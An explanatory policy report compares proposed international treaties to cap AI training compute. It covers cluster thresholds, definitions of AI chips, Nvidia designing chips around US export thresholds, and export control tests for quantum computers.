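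The draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP could have exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. A Brazilian university training a model with 10^23 FLOP would need approval from both. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, so people could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 but could not improve them much.

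### What chip owners would have to do

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to find every cluster in its territory with more than 16 H100-equivalents, bring it into a declared facility, and give the agency a register of these clusters. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days.

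Anyone who wanted to move AI chips, whether within a country or for export, would need the agency's approval, and the government would have to give the agency at least 14 days' notice. Inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working ones until the agency certified their destruction, so that an owner couldn't report chips as scrap and then repair them.

Owners could keep their chips. Most sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are but would get inspectors and monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 would generally have to move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. For example, a university with 40 H100s in one building would have to send them elsewhere, though a laboratory with one server of eight H100s could keep it on site. If inspectors could not establish what a declared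 cluster was doing, the operator would have to turn it off.

The 120-day deadline conflicts with the timetable in one of the draft's appendices. Under that timetable, authorities would find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would still be searching for clusters between 16 and 100 in the second year. Many governments would therefore miss the 120-day deadline even if they tried to comply. A final text could avoid this by setting a separate deadline for each size of cluster. Scher and colleagues discuss this option but note that a slower schedule would also give a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

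### Factories, exports and states outside the agreement

The agency would monitor new chips from manufacture to installation, including the processor, the high-bandwidth memory and the final assembly. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap the world's annual output, leaving enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. The cap is meant to prevent a country from stockpiling chips while in the agreement and then leaving it.

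Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, although the agency would track each sale. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's unanimous approval, even between members, because a factory can produce chips for many years. Sales of either to non-members would face a presumption of denial.

The draft goes further by requiring members to get the agency's permission before selling non-members any chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. The industry has used the 28-nanometre process since about 2011, so the rule would cover many ordinary chips for phones and cars. A country that stayed outside could have trouble supplying industries unrelated to AI, so it would face much more pressure to join than under a ban on AI chips alone.

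Non-members could still rent AI chips inside member countries, where inspectors would monitor the work. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals as a possible extra step. Without that ban, their proposal is less strict on rentals than the American rule of November 2026, because it allows foreign customers as long as inspectors check what they run.

The draft would also ban or closely control research into faster or more efficient AI chips, which would weaken the incentive behind Belfield's agreement. If chip design stopped improving, a country's existing chips would not become outdated, and members would lose much of the leverage they get from selling the next generation. Countries would still need to replace chips that wear out, but that need would be less urgent.

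The draft relies more on making withdrawal difficult. A party would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would also have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before leaving. South Korea, for example, would have to give up much of its semiconductor industry to withdraw. The draft authorises sanctions and, as a last resort, military force against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, including a former member.

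### Why export controls would not be enough

Scher and colleagues keep export controls in their plan but use them mainly against countries outside it. They do not criticise such controls directly, but their reasons for adding the other duties explain why a treaty limited to exports would not achieve their aim.

An export ban does not limit what the exporting country builds. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would be dangerous whoever made it, so a treaty that held China back while American companies continued would do little to address their concern. They also estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

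Export controls also do nothing about chips that buyers already have. According to the draft's commentary, the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the world's total. A hidden cluster of 50,000 H100s could train the same model whether the world had 5 million chips or 50 million. The commentary therefore rejects the view that only new chips need tracking because they will quickly outnumber existing ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

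Better algorithms make existing chips more useful over time. The draft cites research that found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, and the limits on research are probably its most controversial feature.

Mistrust is another reason for inspections. If countries only declared their chips voluntarily, China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some. Export licences would not settle the question, because they do not show what chips either country has at home.

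These arguments apply only if the goal is to halt AI progress everywhere. A government that only wanted to stay ahead of China would have no reason to worry about unmonitored chips in Texas.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept the full agreement soon. They describe one possible path that starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. The two governments would then exchange confidential information each year on their most important AI systems, including their hardware and data centres, and notify each other before major training runs. Limits on chips and training would come later.

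### Other proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an earlier and much shorter draft. It would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and require safeguards for those above 10^21. States would report where they have large concentrations of advanced hardware. The draft does not limit chip sales, and it leaves inspections and an enforcement agency to later negotiations. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second country ratified it, so two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force without affecting anyone who trains large models.

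The draft is stricter than MIRI's about existing models, because it bans their possession and use as well as their development. OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which it released in 2023, because Belfield estimates that training it took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the limit. *Taking control* (2023) recommends the same limit of 10^24 FLOP and proposes a multinational consortium to enforce it and research how to control very powerful AI.

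*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that governments build a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that could stop dangerous training runs. The plan combines limits built into chips, a registry of production and sales, and legal controls on manufacture and export. The paper gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of a first ceiling and suggests that experts revise the figure regularly.

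The most distinctive part of their plan is production quotas. Governments would agree on how many high-performance chips each country could make and then license manufacturers to produce its share. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to the quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled medicines and to those of OPEC, the oil producers' group. The medicine quotas are the more encouraging comparison because a single government can withdraw a manufacturer's licence, whereas OPEC's members are sovereign states that have often pumped more oil than they agreed to.

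Al Ramiah and colleagues propose export rules that would set a limit for each buyer. An international body under the G7, the OECD or the UN would maintain the control list, and national authorities would issue the licences, as they do under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The researchers argue that voluntary measures are too weak, so a treaty would have to make the common rules binding.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) starts with national law. Countries that host AI systems would cap the total computation behind a model's output at 10^27 FLOP and its running speed at 10^20 FLOP/s, the full 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100s. The speed limit is unusual because most of the other proposals restrict training. Companies would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, and developers of the most dangerous systems would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless. Aguirre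 expects some of these measures to need international agreements later.

He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, though he thinks it would need more political will than his own proposal. The ControlAI plan would ban superintelligence for about 20 years, along with AI systems that substantially improve other AI systems or can escape human control. A single international organisation would carry out all frontier AI development.

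*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and recommends a treaty requiring rigorous oversight of AI development above a set amount of computing power. Belfield's agreement also uses such a threshold to decide which projects need checking.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Purpose | Parties | Thresholds | Rule on transfers | Institution |
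|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Reward countries that regulate frontier AI | Chip producers first, then countries that meet the safeguards | Extra scrutiny from 10^26 FLOP; no fixed ceiling | No large exports of top chips to countries that fail the safeguards | International AI Agency |
| Scher and colleagues | Halt progress toward superintelligence | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval from 10^22; declaration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Tracked sales between members; presumption of denial for non-members | Executive Council and Coalition Technical Body |
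| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Make a pause in AI training enforceable | Major chip producers, with global reach | 10^25 FLOP as an example of a first ceiling | Export licences and a quota for each buyer | International oversight body |
| Aguirre | Prevent superintelligence and uncontrolled general AI | Countries that host AI systems | Caps of 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s; reporting from 10^25 FLOP | Acts mainly on use, not sales | National regulators, with international bodies later |
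| *A Narrow Path* | Ban superintelligence for about 20 years | Worldwide | Bans on particular kinds of AI | Acts mainly on development, not sales | One organisation for all frontier development |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Ban dangerous AI | Any state; in force after two ratifications | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; safeguards from 10^21 | No limit on chip sales; ban on transferring AI systems above the cap | Agency to be negotiated |

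The strict training limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half its peak 16-bit speed would reach the lower limit in less than six hours and the higher one in about 234 days. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would have exceeded the lower limit. The higher limit is 50 times the training computation of GPT-4, and Aguirre noted that it was above what any model had used when he wrote.

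Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because better algorithms would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable each year. A higher limit would disrupt fewer companies at first, but governments would probably have to lower it later, when more companies had invested in large models and would resist the change.

### Three meanings of "chip treaty"

Chip treaties can have very different aims. One is to deny chips to rivals. A treaty with this aim would make something like CoCom, the Western export-control group of the Cold War, legally binding, and would not limit what its members build. None of the proposals above is limited to this aim, but the first three phases of the Secure Chips Agreement could have that effect if governments never reached the fourth.

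The complete Secure Chips Agreement would reward safe conduct by offering chips to any country that met the standard. The MIRI draft and the 2023 compute-cap treaty would restrain all countries, including those that lead in AI.

The proposals differ in how they would treat an American company that wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. A treaty meant only to deny chips to China would not affect the company. Under Belfield's plan, it could train the model once it satisfied its regulator. Aguirre's cap would also allow the model. The MIRI draft would forbid it, and Chinese inspectors would help enforce the ban in the United States.

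The proposals differ even more on the largest training runs. Belfield suggests that the allied project could reach training runs of 10^29 FLOP, or 100,000 times the MIRI limit. China would have good reason to ask which kind of treaty it was being offered before it registered any chips, because the same registry could help inspectors enforce a common limit or help the United States find and cut off China's suppliers.

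## How can a treaty define an AI chip?

A chip treaty has to define AI chips before inspectors can count them or exporters can tell which sales need approval. This is difficult because gaming cards, laptop processors and data-centre accelerators can all do the same arithmetic, at very different speeds. A definition could use a chip's purpose, its product name or its speed. The United States has used all three in its export rules, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just outside them. A treaty could also regulate the total computing capacity in one place, as the MIRI draft does.

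### Purpose and product names

A definition by purpose, like the one Epoch AI uses, clearly covers Google's TPUs, which have no use other than AI. It also covers chips built for inference (running finished models). It applies to new designs without an amendment.

A treaty's definition of an AI chip can easily cover too much. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and include NPUs, the small AI processors in recent phones and laptops. Microsoft requires an NPU capable of 40 trillion operations a second in the laptops it brands as Copilot+ PCs. At 8 bits, that is a total processing performance (TPP) of 320, or 2% of an H100's, so inspectors don't need to track these laptops.

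A purpose test can also miss powerful chips, because the manufacturer decides how to describe its product. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would require exporters to add security features to AI chips, would exempt chips "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". A company might avoid that rule by selling a fast chip to data centres as a graphics product. The MIRI draft addresses this by stating that its definition may include hardware that owners can "effectively" repurpose for AI, but that could describe almost any modern processor.

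Product names are much easier to apply, since a customs officer can look for "H100" on an invoice. Scher and colleagues note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the warships to be scrapped by name. Listing by name suited battleships, which took years to build, but Nvidia can release a modified chip under a new name within weeks. A list of Nvidia products would also leave out much of the market. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI, and about half were Nvidia's.

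A numerical threshold can also work much like a list of named chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that could qualify for easier export terms to China. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, just under the limits of 21,000 and 6,500 for those terms. A treaty could name chips openly by listing existing ones and their ratings in an annex. Owners could then look up their chips, and a formula would cover new ones.

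### How Nvidia got round the 2022 threshold

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security first controlled AI chips that had both a speed equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and links that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The link-speed requirement made technical sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. It also excluded gaming cards, which have slow links.

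A chip that failed either test was legal to sell, so Nvidia slowed the links between its chips. Its A100 exchanged 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, and the version for China, the A800, exchanged 400. Nvidia also made a Chinese version of the H100, the H800, cutting the link speed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. Both Chinese versions kept their full speed for AI arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

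A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training as the controlled ones. It dropped the link test and introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area.

The 2023 rule puts a data-centre chip in the top category if it meets either of these tests:

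- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92

A less powerful chip goes into a second category if it meets either of these:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Under the 2023 rule, exporters could send chips in the second category to China if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days.

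The density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Nvidia's L4, for example, is a small data-centre chip with a TPP of about 1,940. Eight of them have nearly the same total TPP as an H100, but each is far below 4,800. The L4 has an area of 294 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.6 and puts it in the top category.

The table applies both rules to Nvidia chips, using the company's published specifications.

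| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| L4 | 1,940 | 6.6 | 64 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |
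| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 8.7 | 64 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| RTX 4090D (gaming) | 4,700 | 7.7 | 64 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The H100 and the H20 both have an area of about 814 square millimetres. The H100, with its TPP of 15,840, is far above the thresholds:

density = 15,840 / 814 = 19.5

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368, and density = 2,368 / 814 = 2.9

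The H20's TPP is just under 2,400, and its density is just under 3.2, the threshold for the second category at that TPP. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres, the density would have reached the threshold and the chip would have needed a licence or a notification. A company can therefore stay below the density threshold by leaving part of a large chip unused, although the extra silicon costs money. Nvidia apparently sold about a million H20s in 2024, according to HotHardware's *TSMC Secures 300,000 H20 AI Chip Order*.

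### Gaming cards and general processors

The 2023 rule uses both speed and purpose to keep most gaming cards off the list. It excludes a chip if its TPP is below 4,800 and the maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, is too fast to qualify, so Nvidia made the slower RTX 4090D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700. The 4090D's density would put it in the top category if Nvidia sold it for data centres.

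A Chinese company can still install such cards in a data centre. They are poor substitutes for H100s in large training runs because they have little memory and slow links, but they can run smaller models well. Excluding them would be reasonable in a treaty aimed at frontier training, but harder to justify in one aimed at every use of AI.

General processors are also becoming faster at AI work. Intel has put circuits for matrix arithmetic in its server processors since 2023, and Cisco's *AI Performance* reports AI inference tests on a server with Intel's Xeon 6 processors. A Xeon 6 with 128 cores, running at 2 gigahertz, can perform about 524 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a theoretical TPP of about 4,200, more than a quarter of an H100's.

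The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a bill introduced in April 2026, would exclude all central processing units (CPUs), whatever their speed. The exclusion is easy to understand, but companies increasingly combine different processors in one product. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia sells "superchips" that join a CPU to one or two GPUs. A treaty with this exclusion should state that adding a CPU to an AI chip does not exempt the whole product.

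The treaty should also define what counts as one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs contain two pieces of silicon joined by a fast connection. If each piece counted as a separate chip, a company could stay under a speed limit by dividing its processor into more pieces.

### What speed leaves out

Arithmetic speed is a poor measure of how well a chip runs language models. To produce each new piece of text, the chip usually has to read much of the model from memory, so its arithmetic units often wait for data. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100, even though its TPP is only 15% as high. *The H20 Problem*, an analysis from the Institute for Progress, described the H20 as optimised for inference and warned that Nvidia was about to export more than 1.3 million H20s to China, worth over $16 billion. BIS stopped the sales in April 2025 by sending Nvidia a letter,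 without changing the published thresholds.

Chips that are good at inference also help with training. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. A treaty that exempted inference chips would leave developers a useful source of computing power for training.

Speed is also becoming a worse guide to a chip's other qualities. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed would increase about 127-fold in a decade and memory bandwidth only about eightfold. TPP would increasingly measure arithmetic speed that chips can't use because their memory can't supply data fast enough.

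The AI OVERWATCH bill would add tests for memory bandwidth and link speed. It would cover any chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, a link speed of at least 1,100, or a combined total of at least 1,700, as well as any chip that met one of the tests for TPP and density. The 2022 rule covered only chips that met both of its tests, so Nvidia could escape it by slowing the links. To escape the bill, Nvidia would have to keep a chip below every threshold. The H20 would be covered because of its memory bandwidth alone.

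Adding tests also makes a definition cover more ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has a memory bandwidth of about 1,790 gigabytes a second, so only the bill's exclusion for chips not meant for data centres would keep it out. A treaty that measured only memory would miss some unusual designs, such as an inference chip built by the American company Groq, which stores data on the chip and has no separate memory of the kind the bill measures. The bill would still cover this chip because of its speed, a TPP of about 6,000.

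The bill would also cover products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to listed ones. In 2022, BIS used a broad phrase to cover products elsewhere on its list that matched the performance of AI chips. Exporters complained that it might be impossible to apply, and in 2023 BIS replaced it with specific entries in nine product categories. A vague phrase would cause more trouble in a treaty, because two governments could disagree about whether it covered a particular chip. Senator Banks's office (2026) published a July news report that a version of the bill had been added to a larger package the Senate was considering.

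A treaty needs a way to check chips against whatever measures it uses. For sales to China, BIS requires laboratory tests of TPP, memory and link speed, and the laboratory can test a sample from each shipment. The exporter must also explain any change in the specifications since the chip went on sale. A treaty could accept results from approved laboratories in several countries, so that no government had to rely on a rival's figures.

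### Counting capacity instead

Scher and colleagues concede that there is no "bright line" between AI chips and other advanced chips. Their draft therefore relies on the total capacity of a group of chips. Inspectors would monitor any group that is large enough and that its owners could configure to train or run AI.

The draft calls such a group a covered chip cluster and sets the threshold at more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any of these conditions:

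- they are physically in the same place
- the total connection speed between separate machines is above 25 gigabits a second
- a network connects them to work on tasks together

The draft sets one H100-equivalent at a TPP of 15,840 and covers clusters above 253,440, or 16 H100-equivalents. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and so are not covered, but adding a third server in the same building would bring all three under the agreement. A group of 32 of Google's TPUv6e chips, another of the draft's examples, equals about 30 H100s and is covered.

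This is a sensible way to treat gaming cards. One RTX 4090 is a third of an H100-equivalent, so an owner would need 48 of them, or about 770 PlayStation 5 consoles, to pass the threshold. But an animation studio or an internet café with 50 high-end gaming computers could have a covered cluster without doing any AI work, because computers in the same place count together even if nobody has connected them.

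The draft could also cover ordinary data centres. By the calculation above, 61 of Intel's largest Xeon 6 processors would exceed the threshold. The draft's formal definition of an AI chip might exclude these processors, because Intel did not design them primarily for AI. But its commentary would include any chips that owners could configure for AI. The draft would allow lighter inspections at sites unlikely to do AI work, such as some military data centres. Without a clear rule on general processors, inspectors might still have to visit thousands of these sites.

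Counting total TPP also has the same weakness with memory as the US list. An owner could keep 107 H20s in one place without exceeding 253,440 TPP. Together they would have about eight times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s, making them far better for running language models. Scher and colleagues argue that memory matters less than speed. That is reasonable for limiting large training runs, but less so if governments are worried about what people do with finished models.

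Another problem is that the draft gives a formula for TPP but does not specify which number length to use for chips that support several. Six of Nvidia's GB300s together stay below the threshold at 8 bits, but only four do at 4 bits. Researchers also calculate H100-equivalents in different ways. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their 8-bit speed, which makes Google's TPUv7 equal to about 2.3 H100s. The parties to a treaty would need to choose one method and publish a rating for each chip.

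Even with the capacity test, the treaty also needs to define an individual AI chip, because the draft's rules on transfers and factories apply before anyone has assembled a cluster. Scher and colleagues leave the precise definition to an annex. For sales, they suggest monitoring transactions above one H100-equivalent, which would exempt someone buying a single gaming card, since even the RTX 5090 is only about 0.4 H100-equivalents.

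### Why 16 H100s?

The threshold is meant to make an illegal training run too slow to be practical on undeclared hardware. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 16 of them would perform:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 = about 15,800 trillion operations a second

At that speed, someone using undeclared chips could reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft starts to require approval, in 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24 FLOP, the level of its ban, would take about two years, and the project would have to stay secret throughout.

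The number 15,840 appears twice in the draft with different meanings. The first is the TPP of one H100, which is its speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, counted in trillions, multiplied by 16 bits. The second is the combined 16-bit speed of 16 H100s, in trillions of operations a second. The numbers match only because both calculations multiply 990 by 16. The combined TPP of the 16 chips is 253,440.

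An owner with more chips could try to split them into groups small enough to stay undeclared. For example, 160 H100s divided among ten buildings could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days if slow connections did not reduce their speed. The draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, and it bars governments from letting owners split up clusters to avoid declaring them. Inspectors would still have to find out that the ten buildings were connected.

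Scher and colleagues also wanted a threshold that few private individuals would exceed. They accept that 16 H100-equivalents may be too high and mention 8 as a possible replacement. That would still allow one ordinary H100 server, but not two together.

### Why the US threshold is 47 times higher

The American rule on remote access also adds up TPP, but its threshold of 12 million is about 47 times the one in the MIRI draft. Using 8-bit numbers, as the MIRI draft assumes, chips totaling 12 million TPP could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days.

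The two thresholds serve different purposes. The American threshold only determines which rentals BIS reviews, and BIS may approve large ones. The MIRI threshold applies to every owner in every member country and has to be low enough to prevent secret training runs. BIS would have to review rentals as small as 17 H100s if it used the MIRI threshold. With the American threshold in the MIRI draft, a developer could break the draft's main ban in about two weeks on undeclared chips.

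Large TPP totals are easy to misread. According to JD Supra, the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule required suppliers in some transactions to send BIS a certificate from the buyer before shipping more than 253 million TPP. That is almost 16,000 H100s, about a thousand times the MIRI threshold of 253,440 TPP. Writing totals in H100-equivalents as well as TPP would help officials notice such differences.

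### Who should be able to change the numbers?

If the treaty text itself defines an AI chip, companies and governments know what they have accepted, and a rival cannot use a technical committee to expand the controls. But chip designers can also design products that fall outside a fixed definition. By November 2022, Nvidia was selling the A800, which US export controls did not yet cover, and BIS did not publish the rule that covered it until October 2023. The formal amendment procedures in most existing treaties would have taken longer.

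Even a well-designed formula can become outdated. In December 2005, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to replace their old measure of computer speed with adjusted peak performance. The United States put the change into law the following April in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Drafting mistakes also need quick correction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected the entry for AI chips less than a month after a revision.

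The MIRI draft's technical body would have emergency powers that help close loopholes but also make ownership less secure. A university could legally buy two H100 servers and later have to declare them because the body had lowered the threshold to 8 H100s.

The AI OVERWATCH bill is more cautious. It would bar BIS from changing the technical tests until two years after the government sends Congress a new AI strategy, a much longer wait than Nvidia needed to redesign the A100. After that, BIS would have to consult Congress at least 30 days before a change took effect and win a majority vote in a committee of government agencies.

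The bill partly makes up for this by using a chip's release date. The stricter category starts at a TPP of 21,000, but at only 4,800 for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, so a company could not escape it by designing a new chip with a TPP of 20,000. A treaty could copy this rule, although it would penalise a new chip that was no more dangerous than an old one.

A treaty could combine certainty with flexibility by fixing some parts of the definition and letting a technical body update others. The text could set out the purpose of the controls, how they apply to gaming cards and general processors, and the minimum cluster size the body could set as a threshold. The body could update the formula, the chip ratings and the threshold, giving existing owners notice except in emergencies. The minimum would protect people with small amounts of hardware, but governments would have to agree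 on a new one if better algorithms made clusters of that size dangerous.

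## How can a treaty define a quantum computer worth controlling?

A treaty could borrow its test for quantum computers from national control lists, which use a machine's number of physical qubits and an error limit that depends on that number. The test measures how advanced the engineering is, but it is a poor measure of what the machine can do. There is also little evidence that quantum computers help train AI, which weakens the case for including them in an AI treaty.

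### Code-breaking and military research

Governments mainly fear that quantum computers will break encryption. The Canadian government's statement on its *Order Amending the Export Control List* (Canada Gazette, 2024) warns that a capable machine might expose national security secrets and the public's personal data. According to Bennett Jones' *Amendments to Canada's Export Control List*, Canada is also concerned that uncontrolled technology could help others develop more advanced military systems. Simulating molecules and materials, for example, is useful for designing both medicines and weapons.

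Existing quantum computers are far too small to break common encryption. In 2025, Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated that just under a million physical qubits with an error rate of 0.1% could break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, in less than a week. In 2019, he and a colleague had put the number at 20 million. Better methods reduced the estimate, and countries that based a treaty threshold on code-breaking would have to lower it as such estimates fell.

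Governments can also defend themselves by changing their encryption. In *The Quantum Revolution*, Freymann, Orbell and colleagues (2026) recommend switching to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist quantum ones. They argue that the US government should treat its 2035 target for the switch as the minimum. Switching does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and hopes to decrypt later.

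The new encryption may also have weaknesses. Much of it depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers assume that the problems behind the new standards are hard for quantum computers, but nobody has proved it. Governments therefore have a reason to keep watching quantum hardware even after they switch to the new encryption.

### Do quantum computers matter for training AI?

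So far, there is almost no evidence that quantum computers offer a practical advantage for AI. In *Global Quantum Law*, Germanò lists "next-generation AI" among the possible applications of quantum computing, but warns against treating it as a general-purpose technology. In April 2025, Chinese researchers reported using the 72-qubit Origin Wukong computer to help fine-tune a language model with a billion parameters. Ordinary chips handle models of that size easily, so the experiment did not show a practical advantage.

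Training a leading model requires processing trillions of words and adjusting billions of weights. A quantum computer would have to load that data piece by piece, which could take more time than its algorithm saves. Reading out the result is also slow, because each measurement gives only one bit per qubit. Researchers may find ways around these limits, but a government worried about AI training in 2026 has little reason to track how many qubits a quantum computer has.

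AI currently does more for quantum computing than quantum computing does for AI. In 2024, for example, Google introduced AlphaQubit, an AI system that identifies errors in quantum computers so they can be corrected.

### The test in the control lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added quantum computers to the US list as entry 4A906. The British regulations in *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* use the same numbers. The EU's entry, 4A506, also relies on qubits and C-NOT errors, according to slides from the Singapore government.

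A C-NOT is a basic operation on two qubits that flips one of them if the other is 1. The rule uses the average error rate for C-NOTs between neighbouring qubits. It counts only physical qubits that meet three conditions:

- the operator can calibrate, set, manipulate and read the qubit
- the machine can perform a two-qubit operation between any pair, though not necessarily directly
- the qubit performs as well as the machine's specifications require

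A machine needs a licence if its error rate is at or below the limit for its size.

| Physical qubits | Controlled if the C-NOT error rate is |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 34 | Not controlled |
| 34–99 | 0.01% or less |
| 100–199 | 0.1% or less |
| 200–349 | 0.2% or less |
| 350–499 | 0.3% or less |
| 500–699 | 0.4% or less |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% or less |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% or less |
| 2,000 or more | Any rate |

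The error-rate limit is higher for larger machines because they can correct more errors. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the tolerable rate levels off at about 1% for 2,000 qubits.

Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits and an average two-qubit error rate of about 0.33%. The control covers machines of that size only if their error rate is 0.1% or lower, so it doesn't cover Willow. A 500-qubit machine of the same quality would need an export licence, because the threshold at that size is 0.4%.

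IonQ, an American company, said in 2025 that it planned a 256-qubit machine with an error rate of 0.01%. The rule would clearly cover this machine, because its error rate would be a twentieth of the 0.2% limit for its size.

Helios, which the company Quantinuum launched in November 2025, is a closer case. It has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08%. The limit for 98 qubits is 0.01%, so the rule doesn't cover Helios. The rule would cover it if it had two more qubits of the same quality, because the limit jumps to 0.1% at 100 qubits. A treaty could avoid this jump by using a smooth formula instead of steps. It should also define a "working" qubit independently of the maker's specifications. Otherwise a company might sell a machine with 99 qubits enabled and switch on the rest later.

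### Why the number of qubits misleads

Errors build up during a computation. If each C-NOT fails with probability p, the chance of completing 1,000 of them without an error is (1 − p)^1,000. This chance is about 90% at an error rate of 0.01%, 45% at Helios's rate and 4% at Willow's. A small, accurate machine can therefore run programs that would fail on a larger one with a higher error rate.

Some devices with thousands of qubits are not general-purpose quantum computers. D-Wave's Advantage2 has more than 4,400 qubits, but it is an annealer, a machine that searches for low-energy solutions to optimisation problems. The US and British rules exempt annealers because they cannot run the standard code-breaking algorithm. In 2025 physicists at the California Institute of Technology held 6,100 atoms in place as qubits but did not perform two-qubit operations, so their array would fail the rule's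 second condition.

Counting logical qubits, which combine several physical ones to correct errors, would come closer to measuring what a machine can do. Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048 needs about 1,400 logical qubits, each made from roughly 700 physical ones. Quantinuum has made 48 logical qubits from the 98 physical qubits in Helios, but they are much less protected against errors than those in Gidney's design. A treaty that counted logical qubits would therefore also have to specify how many operations they must complete before failing. That would be a better test for code-breaking than the present one, but it would be triggered later, when a rival might already have most of the technology.

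### Where did the number 34 come from?

Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada adopted matching limits after Russia blocked a quantum entry in the Wassenaar Arrangement. For months, governments would not publicly explain the threshold. The French embassy attributed the limits to "multilateral negotiations", according to PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export*. The British government refused a freedom of information request for the reasoning, citing national security.

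In July 2024 DFN, Germany's research network, complained in *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* that the export limits had no valid official justification and covered machines too weak for practical use.

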